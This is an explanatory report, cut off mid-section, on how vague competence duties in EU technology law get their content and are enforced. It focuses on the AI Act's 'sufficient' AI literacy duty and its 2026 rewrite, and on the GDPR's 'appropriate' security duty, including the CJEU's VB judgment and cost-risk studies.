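# Vague competence standards in technology regulation and how they are enforced

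## Vague legal duties and how they acquire content

Technology laws often require a company to be careful enough, skilled enough or safe enough without specifying how much is enough. Such a duty is called an open-textured standard, and people have to work out its content case by case. European Union law relies heavily on these duties, which now apply to most organisations that handle personal data, sell consumer goods or use artificial intelligence at work.

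The EU AI Act, for example, originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (as quoted by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX). The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since softened that duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in its article *Security of processing*, requires organisations to protect personal data with "a level of security appropriate to the risk". *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), on medical devices, requires devices to be safe, with any remaining risks acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient, "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art".

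None of the three contains a number. A hospital's IT manager cannot learn from the word "appropriate" whether staff passwords need eight characters or sixteen, and a personnel manager cannot learn from "sufficient" whether a one-hour course is enough.

### The vehicle in the park

The usual starting point is a rule that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), which forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, because otherwise nobody could use it to lay down a rule. Around that core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which resemble the standard case in some ways and differ from it in others. Logic cannot settle those cases, because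 it only shows what follows once someone has decided whether roller skates are vehicles. A person has to make that decision and take responsibility for it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general words their "open texture".

Hart also described a bad way of making the decision, in which a judge pictures the standard case, picks out some of its features (it runs on land, it can carry a person, it propels itself) and treats them as the test in every context. The test would ban an electric toy car and admit a bicycle, a line that nobody thinking about the park would draw. A compliance department can make the same mistake with "appropriate" security if it copies the visible features of one well-protected company into a checklist and applies it to a business with quite different risks.

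The American jurist Lon Fuller objected to Hart's picture in the same year. He imagined citizens who want to set up a military truck, in perfect working order, as a war memorial in the park. The truck would count as a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller held that nobody could know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for (Schauer, 2008, *Vehicles in the Park*). He thought Hart had reduced interpretation to deciding what single words cover, and he doubted that language alone could give any word a core of settled meaning.

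The quarrel matters less for the duties in this report than for vehicles, because the drafters wrote the purpose into the sentence by requiring security appropriate *to the risk*. The larger difference is that "appropriate" has a smaller core of clear cases than "vehicle", and most of them are failures. A clinic that leaves its patient records on a public web server with no password has failed on any reading. Above that level, competent people will disagree about a wide range of cases, and most organisations fall within that range.

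### What rules and standards cost

A rule, by contrast, is a legal duty whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance. For example, the GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities after it becomes aware of a personal data breach. The law firm guide *Security of Personal Data Under GDPR* (Willkie) gives this deadline alongside the vaguer security duty. Even with a fixed deadline, people can argue about when a company "became aware". The separate duty to warn the people affected depends on how likely the breach is to put them at high risk (Eduverse, *Security of processing and breach notification*). Most laws mix the two forms like this, often within one article.

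The most influential economic account of how lawmakers should choose between rules and standards is Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). It distinguishes the two by timing: a rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone judges what they did. Rules take more work to write, because the lawmaker has to study the problem and settle the details first. Standards take more work to use, because everyone subject to one has to predict how an official will apply it, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and the official then has to work out the answer in each case. A law is written once but may be used many times, so the more often it will be used, the stronger the case for a rule.

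Suppose a lawmaker wants firms to protect their customers' accounts and can impose either a detailed rule or a duty to take "appropriate" measures. Suppose also that one firm in a hundred (an invented figure) ends up in a contested case.

| Invented figures, in euros | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law, once | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Finding out what to do, per firm | 900 | 10,000 |
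| Deciding one contested case | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| **Total for 10 firms** | **2,010,000** | **310,000** |
| **Total for 100,000 firms** | **102,000,000** | **1,100,200,000** |

With the cost of contested cases spread over all firms, each firm adds €1,000 to the total cost under the rule and €11,000 under the standard. The rule costs €1.8 million more to write but saves €10,000 per firm, so the two cost the same at 180 firms. The standard costs less than a sixth as much as the rule with ten firms and nearly eleven times as much with 100,000.

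Kaplow added that people are more likely to comply with a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires, whereas a standard whose content is settled later can guide them only as well as they can guess that content. This would strengthen the case for rules where there are many small firms that cannot afford advice.

A common complaint against rules is that they are crude, catching harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct. Kaplow thought this complaint confuses when the law gets its content with how detailed that content is. A rule can have fifty tiers for fifty kinds of firm, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at a single fact. But a detailed rule takes more work to write, so whether it is worth writing depends on the number of *similar* cases. For this purpose, a hundred thousand firms with a hundred thousand different problems count as fewer cases than their number suggests.

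The other common complaint is that rules go out of date as technology changes. This has little effect on the cost comparison. If the lawmaker in the example has to write the rule five times, firms under the standard also have to work out five times what is appropriate, and the break-even point only rises from 180 firms to 196. The greater harm comes before each rewrite, when firms have to follow an outdated rule and may get no credit for doing something better.

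Counting companies can considerably understate how often a duty applies. Very few companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so a count of companies would favour standards. But a duty may apply to each model release or each security incident.

### Effort and outcome

Duties also differ in what they hold a person responsible for. *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens* traces the classic distinction to the French jurist René Demogue, who proposed it at the beginning of the twentieth century. A person with an obligation of result must bring about a stated outcome, while a person with an obligation of means must make a proper effort and can meet the duty even if the outcome never occurs.

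In *Non-Performance (Breach) of Contracts*, Lando (2004) gives the example of a doctor, who performs the contract by treating a patient with best efforts, even if the patient is not cured. The patient bears the risk of failure. The doctor's effort is judged by what a normal person would do in similar circumstances, and a professional must meet the standards of the profession.

Deschamps, writing about the liability of physicians, argued that an obligation of means is no less strong or constraining than an obligation of result, although its application remains ambiguous. That seems right, at least where the profession's own standards are high. A surgeon who closes a wound with an instrument still inside has breached an obligation of means, even if the patient recovers.

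Of the opening examples, the AI literacy duty is clearly a duty of effort, since companies only had to act "to their best extent". The medical device duty is framed as a duty of result, because the device must be safe. But what counts as safe depends on acceptable risk and the state of the art, so applying the definition still involves some judgement about effort. The GDPR's security duty is harder to classify, because it requires measures and also specifies the level of security they should reach.

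### What vagueness is not

People who dislike a vague duty often have some other complaint in mind, and the remedy depends on which one it is.

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose what to do about a case. It can be wide even when the duty is exact. A notice sent after five days clearly misses a 72-hour deadline, but the authority may still have to decide whether that merits a warning or a fine. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, *may* open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It would still have that choice if the duty were clearer.

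Proportionality means that the burden of a duty varies with size, risk or cost. Lawmakers can write this into a rule vaguely, as in the GDPR, which lets an organisation take the cost of a security measure into account, or precisely, as in the same 2026 amendment, which entitles small and medium-sized enterprises to a simplified form for their technical documentation. A published definition determines which firms qualify.

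Vagueness is also different from low ambition. The medical device duty is vague but demands a high level of protection, while a duty such as "Every employee shall watch a ten-minute video once a year" is precise and almost worthless. If a lawmaker answers complaints about vagueness by replacing a demanding general duty with an exact but trivial one, the law becomes easier to enforce and achieves less.

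### Who fills in the word

Somebody still has to turn "appropriate" into a decision about passwords. Four parties can do so, and they come in at different times.

The regulated firm is the first to interpret a vague duty, because it has to act before anyone judges it. It looks at its own risks, picks some measures and perhaps writes down its reasons. Its interpretation binds nobody else. But regulators examine only a fraction of firms, so for most firms, most of the time, their own interpretation is probably the only one ever applied to their conduct.

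A regulator can publish guidance before any harm occurs. For example, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, can issue general guidance and opinions (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). After a complaint or breach, the regulator decides whether the firm involved did enough, and other firms can read the decision.

Standards bodies can give a vague duty content before any harm occurs. In these organisations, experts, many of them from the regulated industries, agree on technical specifications. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A firm that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement, as described in the section on product safety law. The weakness is that standards can arrive late. According to the European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act,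 late standards were among the delays that made the compliance burden heavier than expected.

Courts usually interpret a vague duty last, after someone has suffered harm or a firm has contested a regulator's decision. A court decides one dispute at a time and may take years, but its reading outranks the others, and an interpretation by the Court of Justice of the European Union applies in every member state. Hart observed that judges may give a word in a criminal statute its ordinary meaning because that is fairer to the accused, even at some cost to the law's aims. This principle of fair notice limits how far an authority can extend a vague duty.

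Lawmakers sometimes try to clarify vague standards themselves, with mixed success. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under its preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The preamble helps by listing some techniques, such as refusal training and output filters, but otherwise it defines one vague term with two more and leaves the firm to decide what is adequate.

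Published guidance blurs Kaplow's distinction between rules, which get their content before people act, and standards, which get it afterwards. Once a standards body has published detailed guidance on a vague duty, a firm can treat the duty much as it would treat a rule, though it remains free to meet the duty another way. A vague duty on which nobody has published guidance is fully a standard, and is expensive for everyone it covers.

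### Three bodies of law

The GDPR governs the handling of personal data. It has applied since May 2018 to organisations that decide why and how to use the data and to those that process it on their behalf. Each EU member state has a data protection authority that enforces the regulation, and individuals can also sue for compensation. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU.

In EU product safety law, specific statutes cover products such as medical devices, machinery and toys, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), on general product safety, fills the gaps for consumer goods. It replaced a 2001 directive and has applied since 13 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/988* (2023). Its main requirement is that products be "safe". The factors it lists for judging safety, set out in Eduverse's *The general safety requirement and its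 assessment*, include international standards, voluntary certification schemes, industry codes, the state of the art and what consumers can reasonably expect. National market surveillance authorities enforce EU product safety laws and warn each other about dangerous goods through a shared alert system, the Safety Gate, which EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU* describes. For some higher-risk products, a manufacturer also needs approval before sale from a notified body, an organisation that a state has authorised to check them.

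The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It puts duties on providers, who develop AI systems or models and supply them under their own name, and on deployers, who use AI systems in their work. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* gives the full definitions. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and most systems that a company builds on its own model. Both began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National preparation was slow. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming a contact point, the Commission's list had entries for eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Companies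 whose general-purpose models were already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

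## "Sufficient": the AI literacy duty in the EU AI Act

From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act made every company that supplied an AI system in the EU or used one at work responsible for a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among its people. The duty applied to a bank with a credit-scoring model and to a bakery whose assistant wrote the newsletter with a chatbot. On 27 July 2026, the EU's legislators removed the word "sufficient" from the article, six days before national authorities began to enforce it. Those authorities therefore never had to decide what the word meant during the almost eighteen months it was in force.

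### The original wording

Article 4 required companies to "ensure" a sufficient level of AI literacy, which sounds like an obligation of result, but the words "to their best extent" made it an obligation of means. The word "their" tied the effort to what each company could manage, so a bank had to do more than a bakery. The European Commission never read the phrase in its strict literal sense, which would have been severe for a rich company because it could nearly always have trained its staff a little more.

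The duty extended beyond employees to other people who operate or use AI systems on the firm's behalf. The European Commission's 2025 question-and-answer page, *AI Literacy*, gives contractors, service providers and clients as examples. In *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement*, the law firm Travers Smith found the inclusion of clients surprising, since it implies that clients use AI on their supplier's behalf.

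Article 3(56) defines AI literacy by what it enables people to do, which is to "make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to recognise AI's opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. It covers those who supply or use AI as well as the people whom AI affects. The standard for "sufficient" has to come from this definition, so a sufficient level would be whatever level makes a deployment "informed", another undefined word. Recital 20 in the preamble, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), adds a third by describing the aim as giving people "the necessary notions" for informed decisions.

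Article 4 also required firms to consider their people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they would use the system, and the people on whom they would use it. These factors indicate who needs more training and who needs less. Someone who ranks job applicants with an AI tool needs to know more than someone who writes a newsletter with one, and an experienced engineer needs less teaching than a novice. But the article set no baseline, so a personnel manager could work out that the recruiter needed more training than the newsletter writer and still not know whether either had enough.

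Even the scope of Article 4 was open to argument. Cabral (2025), a doctoral researcher at the University of Minho, pointed out that the definition of literacy refers to people's rights and obligations under the Act. The Act creates no rights or obligations for AI systems outside its risk categories, such as an ordinary spam filter, so Cabral concluded that Article 4 cannot apply to them. This reading relies heavily on a subordinate clause, and the legislators do not seem to have shared it. In the preamble to their 2026 amendment, they described the old Article 4 as binding "all providers and deployers of AI systems". Cabral's reading would also have saved firms less work than it seems to, because a firm would have to examine each of its systems before claiming the exemption.

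The bodies that usually define a vague term did not define "sufficient". No authority could enforce the article until August 2026, and no technical standard or approved course gave a firm a legal presumption that it had done enough. Firms therefore had to rely on the Commission's guidance and their own judgement.

### What the Commission told firms

The AI Office said in the questions and answers that it would not "impose strict requirements" on what counts as sufficient, because the subject is broad and the technology changes fast. At a minimum, it said, a firm should give its people a general understanding of AI and of the systems it uses, consider whether it develops AI or only uses it and what risks its particular systems pose, and then fit its measures to what its people already know and the setting in which they work. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, passed the same considerations on to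 Spanish firms.

Some of the answers are more concrete. Staff who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text should know about its specific risks, such as "hallucination", language models' tendency to make things up. A degree in AI development normally makes a person literate enough, though the firm should still check whether that person knows the legal and ethical side. The closest the answers come to naming a clear failure is the warning that asking staff to read a system's instructions for use may well be "ineffective and insufficient".

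In most of its other answers, the Commission told firms that they did not need a certificate, an AI officer, a governance board or a set training format. An internal record of training or other guidance was enough. Firms also did not have to measure what their employees knew, although in the same answer the Commission repeated that they should ensure a sufficient level. A firm that followed this advice was aiming for a level that nobody had defined and that it did not have to check. This is not strictly a contradiction, because the duty was one of effort, but a proper effort would normally include some follow-up, as it does for a doctor who prescribes a treatment.

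The Commission updated the page on 27 July 2026, the day the new wording took effect. It also keeps a public repository of literacy practices. According to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*, the repository contains more than 40 initiatives from companies and public bodies, gathered through two surveys. The AI Office checks entries for transparency and reliability before accepting them, but it does not evaluate or endorse them, and copying one does not create a presumption of compliance. Firms can get ideas from the repository but cannot learn from it whether any of the practices are sufficient.

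### What firms did

Good figures on how firms responded are scarce. The repository holds programmes that organisations volunteered, presumably because they thought the programmes were good. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that organisations across Europe kept strengthening their programmes even when it looked as though the duty might be loosened. Roccia deals with such organisations, so the report is informed, but it is not a count.

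The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports cost figures from a survey of signatories to its AI Pact, a voluntary network in which companies share compliance practices. About 36% of respondents put their additional annual cost at €10,000 or less, 17% at between €10,000 and €50,000, 3% at somewhat more and 8% at over €100,000. These percentages are consistent with 36 answers, 13 of which gave no figure. Nearly half of the companies had more than 750 employees. The survey therefore shows that some large, interested firms spent substantial sums, but it gives little evidence about small businesses such as bakeries.

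From this the Commission's staff estimated a cost for the whole EU. They assumed that Article 4 cost a company up to €1,000 a year on average, beyond the training it would have given anyway, and multiplied this by the 222,750 companies with ten or more employees that used AI, which gave €222.75 million a year. The company count is given to the nearest ten, but the €1,000 is a guess, so the total is less precise than it looks. The count is also out of date. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), a brief for the European think tank Interface, cites Eurostat's finding that the share of such companies using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. At the 2025 share, the same €1,000 gives a total of €330 million a year.

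The content of the training may matter more than its cost. Velasco and colleagues observe that employers mostly train people to use AI productively, while the Act concerns whether they understand how AI systems fail and cause harm. An employee can become very good at getting a chatbot to write a fluent report without getting better at noticing invented figures in it.

### How legislators rewrote the duty

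The Commission's original draft of the AI Act did not include the literacy duty in Article 4. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted deployers of high-risk systems to have competent people, and Parliament then added a general duty for everyone. Because the Commission had not proposed this duty, the impact assessment for the Act did not cover it.

In November 2025 the Commission tried to remove the AI literacy duty. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) calls it an "unspecified obligation", and in slides for the member states, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), officials wrote that it "causes concerns due to vagueness". The staff working document went further, finding that the duty "does not achieve its objective". It is hard to see how anyone could have established that when the duty was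 nine months old, no authority could yet enforce it, and the Commission had told firms that they need not measure what their employees knew. Firms may well have been confused and annoyed, which is a reason to change a law, but that does not show that the duty failed.

Under the proposal, quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), the Commission and the member states would merely "encourage" companies to act. Parliament wanted to keep the companies' duty in a proportionate form. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament's two lead committees adopted their report five days later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The final text kept the compromise that negotiators reached in May. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the outcome as an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary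 scheme.

| | 2 February 2025 to 26 July 2026 | Commission's proposal | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | Commission and member states | Providers and deployers |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure AI literacy, "to their best extent" | Encourage firms to take measures to ensure it | Take measures to "support the development" of it |
| Level | "Sufficient" | "Sufficient" | None stated |

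The Commission wanted to keep the vague word "sufficient" but release companies from the duty. The legislators instead dropped the word and kept the duty on companies. They also added a sentence stating that firms do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". This mostly confirms the earlier position, since the old duty only required firms to act "to their best extent". The larger change is that firms must now try to help their people improve, whereas before they had to try to bring them to a certain level. The wording of the factors they must weigh is unchanged.

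The legislators gave their reasons in recital 8 of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Stakeholders had reported that "stringent obligations" to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every type of provider and deployer. Data indicated an additional compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The legislators also held that AI literacy should be a strategic priority for companies whatever the law requires.

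The last reason is an odd one for weakening the duty, since companies that already treat literacy as a priority lose little by having to do so, and the duty exists for the others. The burden on small firms is a better reason, though the Commission's only figure for it was the guess of €1,000. The recital omits the Commission's own complaint that the duty is vague. Its objection that the duty is "stringent" is nearly the opposite, and the new wording addresses only that objection. "Measures to support the development of AI literacy" is no clearer than "a sufficient level", but it is easier to satisfy, so fewer firms will have to worry about exactly what the duty requires.

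Two further paragraphs in the new article may make the duty clearer. The Commission now has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit, has to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Neither the examples nor the recommendations will bind companies. But a small firm that copies one of the Commission's examples will be in a far better position than one that copied a repository entry, because the law describes those examples as showing "how to comply".

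### Who can enforce it, and with what

Market surveillance authorities in each member state, not the AI Office, enforce the literacy duty. Article 99 of the Act sets maximum fines for breaches of particular provisions, but as Cabral pointed out in 2025, the literacy duty is not among them. Member states may create their own penalties, and the European Commission told firms that authorities could impose these in proportion to the seriousness of the breach and whether the firm was negligent. Cabral objected that this leads to fragmentation, because a company might be fined in one country for something that brings only an order to improve in another. Cabral also doubted that authorities would prioritize a duty that legislators had left out of the list of fines.

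Authorities will therefore probably enforce Article 4 after an incident or alongside another breach of the Act. The Commission wrote that sanctions would be more likely after an incident that resulted from poor training or guidance. Travers Smith expected regulators to treat missing training as an aggravating factor when they punish other breaches of the Act, and thought this more likely than a case about literacy alone.

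An injured person could also sue, but under national law, because the AI Act creates no right to compensation. The claimant would have to prove the damage and that a lack of AI literacy caused it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts presume causation in some cases. Cabral did not expect it to help much here, since a poorly trained employee is not a defect in a product.

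Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) takes the liability route more seriously. In *AI literacy*, its guidance on the amended article, it warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results, so it advises firms to keep good records of their measures. The agency cites no decision or judgment under Article 4. Neither do Velasco and colleagues, but their brief appeared only three weeks after enforcement began, which left very little time for a case to arise.

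### Measuring literacy

The Act gives firms no way of deciding how much AI literacy each person needs, and Velasco and colleagues try to supply one. They sort people by how they interact with AI and by what could go wrong, ignoring job title and seniority.

The baseline tier covers everyone who works for the organisation, including contractors. They should know what AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and common risks such as fabricated output, bias and data leaks. The operational tier is for people whose job requires them to use an AI system. They should know how that system fails, how to check its output and when to pass a problem on. The oversight tier is for those who operate or oversee high-risk systems, for instance in recruitment or credit scoring. They must be able to recognise a malfunction and know when to override the system. Each tier includes the requirements of the ones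 below it. Someone who occasionally uses a chatbot stays in the baseline tier unless they rely on it for their job.

To apply the scheme, a firm lists its systems and the people who use them, assigns each person to a tier, trains them, records what it did and why, and reviews the result when systems or roles change. This is sensible, and much more usable for a small firm than the article's list of factors. It does less to settle what is sufficient, because for most employees it requires evidence of the training the firm supplied, not of what the employee learned. In the baseline tier, a record of awareness training is enough. The operational tier adds training records for the specific system and a written explanation of why the training fits the role. Only the oversight tier requires an assessment of the person.

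Velasco and colleagues are aware of this and blame the lack of a usable test. Researchers call a test validated when they have evidence that its scores track the ability it is supposed to measure. According to the brief, the most recent systematic review of AI literacy scales, Lintner's 2024 paper, found that the validated ones were designed for students and the general public. Few had been through more than basic checks, and none had been tested across cultures, although the Act applies in 27 countries.

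A test for workers would also be harder to build than one for students. An accountant might correctly explain in an exam that chatbots invent sources, yet still paste an invented source into a client letter when busy. The Act's definition concerns informed deployment, so the test would have to resemble the work itself, which varies from job to job.

This is why the brief advises against certificates for now. The Commission doesn't require certificates or accredit courses, so sellers of training have a strong incentive to offer courses that look compliant and little incentive to find out whether anyone learned from them. A certificate issued today would make an untested course look rigorous. The United Kingdom, by contrast, gives a government-backed digital badge to people who complete short courses that match a national skills benchmark. Employees can take the badge to their next employer,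 which Velasco and colleagues also want, and small firms can recognise it without hiring a consultant. But the benchmark is a check on the course, so an employer who treats the badge as a measure of the holder's skills is reading too much into it.

The brief's two versions have the same title and date but differ on how weak the evidence is. In the PDF, Velasco and colleagues write that no published evidence shows any literacy programme, public or private, doing what Article 4 calls for. On Interface's website, they omit this claim and write only that validated assessments would let organisations find out whether programmes do so. The web version is safer to rely on, because it is hard to establish that no such evidence exists anywhere. Under either version, a firm that wanted to prove in 2025 that its staff were "sufficiently" literate had no accepted instrument for doing so.

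### One video under both wordings

Suppose a company with 300 employees shows all of them the same 20-minute video. The video explains what AI is, warns that chatbots make things up, and tells people not to paste customer data into them. The company's software logs who reached the end. The staff consists of 150 warehouse workers who never use an AI system, 140 office workers who use a chatbot for letters and translations, and ten recruiters who use an AI tool to rank job applicants.

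Under the old wording, the duty hardly applies to the warehouse workers, since it concerns people who deal with AI systems. The company has probably done enough for the office staff. In its answer about ChatGPT, the Commission asks that they know the tool's specific risks, and the video covers the main one. It is unknown whether they check their translations more carefully afterwards, and the company did not have to find out.

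The recruiters' situation is different because the video does not mention the ranking tool or the applicants, who may miss out on a job because of it. Article 4 required the company to consider both the context of use and the people affected, but the company considered neither. An authority could have made this case without defining "sufficient", by asking why the recruiters got the same video as the warehouse staff. It could also have argued that the video did not meet the "best extent" standard, because a company of this size could have given ten people more than 20 minutes of training.

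Under the new wording, the video plainly meets the duty for the office staff, because teaching chatbot users about the risks of chatbots supports the development of their AI literacy. The company can now argue that the video is also enough for the recruiters, since it taught them something and the law no longer sets a level they should reach. That argument is weak, because the company still had to take the context and the applicants into account.

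The old and new wordings differ more if an inspector interviews the ten recruiters and finds that none can say what the ranking is based on. Before the amendment, that would have been direct evidence that their literacy was insufficient, and the company would have had to argue that it had done its best. Now it is at most a sign that the company chose its measures badly, and the company can answer that it never had to guarantee what any individual knows.

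The company could also protect itself with little effort. The Bundesnetzagentur expects a firm's choices to be "plausible and understandable" and recommends that firms start by identifying who uses which system and for what. A two-page note that does this, plus a one-hour session on the ranking tool, would answer nearly everything an authority could ask under Article 4. The company would still fall short under the three-tier scheme, because its recruiters belong in the oversight tier and should be assessed. The AI Act separately requires that people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary competence. The amendment kept this requirement but postponed it, and for recruitment tools it applies from 2 December 2027.

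## "Appropriate": security under the GDPR

The word "appropriate" in the GDPR has a much longer enforcement record than "sufficient" in the AI Act. Since May 2018, authorities have fined hundreds of organisations under Article 32, which covers the security of personal data, and the EU's highest court has ruled on how to interpret it.

Controllers (the organisations that decide how to use personal data) and processors (those that handle it for them) must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to reach a level of security "appropriate to the risk". When choosing measures, they must weigh the state of the art, the costs of implementation, how likely and severe the risks to people are, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of what they do with the data.

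The article also names four things that the measures should include:

- pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and encryption
- the ability to keep systems confidential, intact, available and resilient
- the ability to restore data quickly after an incident
- a process for regularly testing whether the measures work

Even this list is conditional, because the article introduces it with the words "as appropriate". The fourth item matters most for paper compliance because, unlike the Commission's guidance on AI literacy, it calls for an organisation to find out whether its measures work.

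An organisation may use an approved code of conduct or certificate as evidence that it complied, but neither is conclusive. Article 5 repeats the security duty for controllers as a basic principle of the GDPR, and breaching that principle raises the maximum fine for large companies from 2% to 4% of worldwide turnover.

### Weighing cost against risk

Article 32 lists the factors to weigh but gives no method for weighing them. In *An Economic Analysis of Appropriateness under Article 32 GDPR*, Selzer, Woods and Böhme (2021) tried to estimate both the costs of security measures and the risks. They estimated costs by interviewing 27 organisations about measures for keeping emails confidential, making sure that employees know the data protection rules, and restricting physical access to personal data. They estimated risks from 13 court decisions on compensation under the GDPR and 85 fines that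 cited Article 32. They then applied the figures to three imaginary companies.

| Euros, for processing of ordinary risk | 10 employees | 250 employees | 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures, one-off cost | 25,200 | 139,000 | 2.46 million |
| Measures, cost per year | 78,400 | 211,000 | 1.31 million |
| Average fine | 5,600 | 77,000 | 9 million |
| Expected fines per year, at the observed rate | under 0.01 | under 1 | 7,500 |
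| Expected loss per year, at a 25% risk | 2,230 | 20,000 | 2.25 million |

The company with 250 employees could expect a fine about once in 100,000 years, so an average fine of €77,000 comes to 77 cents a year. Since people can suffer harm without any authority acting, Selzer and colleagues repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of a violation, which is closer to survey figures. They also added €3,300 to the fine for compensation and legal costs, which brought the expected loss to about €20,000. The company would still be spending €211,000 a year to avoid that loss.

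For the largest company the measures seem to pay for themselves, but this depends on two very large fines. Without them, the average fine for large companies falls from €9 million to €1.1 million, and the expected loss falls to under €300,000. The largest fine in the data, €204.6 million, matches the one the UK regulator announced for British Airways in 2019. The airline eventually had to pay about £20 million, according to HSF Kramer's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches*.

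The cost estimates depend just as much on what they include. Staff who register visitors during the day account for €147,000 of the medium company's €211,000, and for €73,800 of the ten-person company's €78,400. Hardly anyone would call a full-time gatekeeper appropriate for a ten-person office, and a gatekeeper does nothing against an attacker on the internet. A sensible balance therefore requires assessing separately what each measure adds.

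The bigger difficulty is that a fine is a poor measure of the harm to the people whose data leaks, which is the risk the article requires organisations to weigh. Suppose the medium company holds data on 50,000 people, and its measures cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 25% to 5% (invented figures). On average, that spares 10,000 people a year from a breach, so the €211,000 is worth spending if a breach does more than about €21 of harm to each person. Nobody knows whether it does, and court awards are little help in estimating the harm, because the claimant received nothing in eight of the 13 decisions.

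Selzer and colleagues say that the GDPR does not allow a purely economic weighing that favours saving money. Their calculation is better evidence about incentives, because it suggests that a company that cared only about fines would have little reason to protect data. Their interviewees had other reasons, such as keeping customers and protecting their reputation, but 16 of the 27 organisations had never considered what a breach would cost them.

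In the cost table, general privacy training for 250 employees costs about €35,700 a year and is part of the package for ordinary risk. A test at the end would add €4,900 a year and is included only in the package for high risk.

### A breach does not prove the case

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that attackers had broken into the national revenue agency's computer system and that personal data from it had appeared online. The breach affected more than six million people. One of them, identified in court as VB, sued the agency for 1,000 leva (about €510) for her fear that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. The first court dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article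 32.

The result was the CJEU's judgment in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note in a data protection law journal, calls it the first CJEU judgment specifically about the GDPR's security requirements.

The CJEU first held that a successful attack is not enough to show that the measures were inappropriate. The GDPR sets up a system to manage risk rather than eliminate it, so controllers have to avoid breaches only "in so far as it is at all possible". The regulation also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that their measures were adequate, which would be pointless if every breach proved them inadequate. This reasoning largely treats the security duty as an obligation of means, although a demanding one.

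The Court then placed the burden of proof on the controller, so the agency had to show that its security was appropriate. If claimants bore that burden, the Court reasoned, the right to compensation would lose much of its effect. An individual claimant can rarely know how a tax authority configures its servers.

The judgment also requires national courts to examine the evidence in two steps. They must first identify the risks of a breach, how likely each is and what it could do to people. Then they must check whether the measures fit those risks, given the state of the art, the costs and the nature of the processing. The controller has some discretion in choosing measures, but the court must look beyond how the controller intended to meet its duty and examine the measures themselves, how the controller applied them and what practical effect they had. Written security policies therefore cannot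 satisfy the test unless people followed them.

An expert's report cannot automatically settle whether security was appropriate either. A national rule that always required a report could make claims too difficult, and a rule that treated one as conclusive would let the expert decide instead of the judge. The fact that the attacker was an outsider does not excuse the controller. A controller with inadequate security can escape liability only by proving that the inadequacy did not cause the damage.

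### How authorities read the word

Authorities had been deciding such cases for years before the Court ruled. *Data Security on the Ground* (Marjanov, Konstantinou et al., 2023) examines how they did so. In August 2021 the researchers found roughly 200 fines related to Article 32. They picked 50 cases from 19 EU countries and the UK, chosen to resemble the full set in country, year and size of fine. Two researchers read the decisions, mostly in machine translation, and recorded whether an incident had occurred, whether the threat was internal or external, whether anyone had acted maliciously, what kind of mistake was involved, whether the data were sensitive, whether the people concerned were vulnerable, and whether the organisation was public or private.

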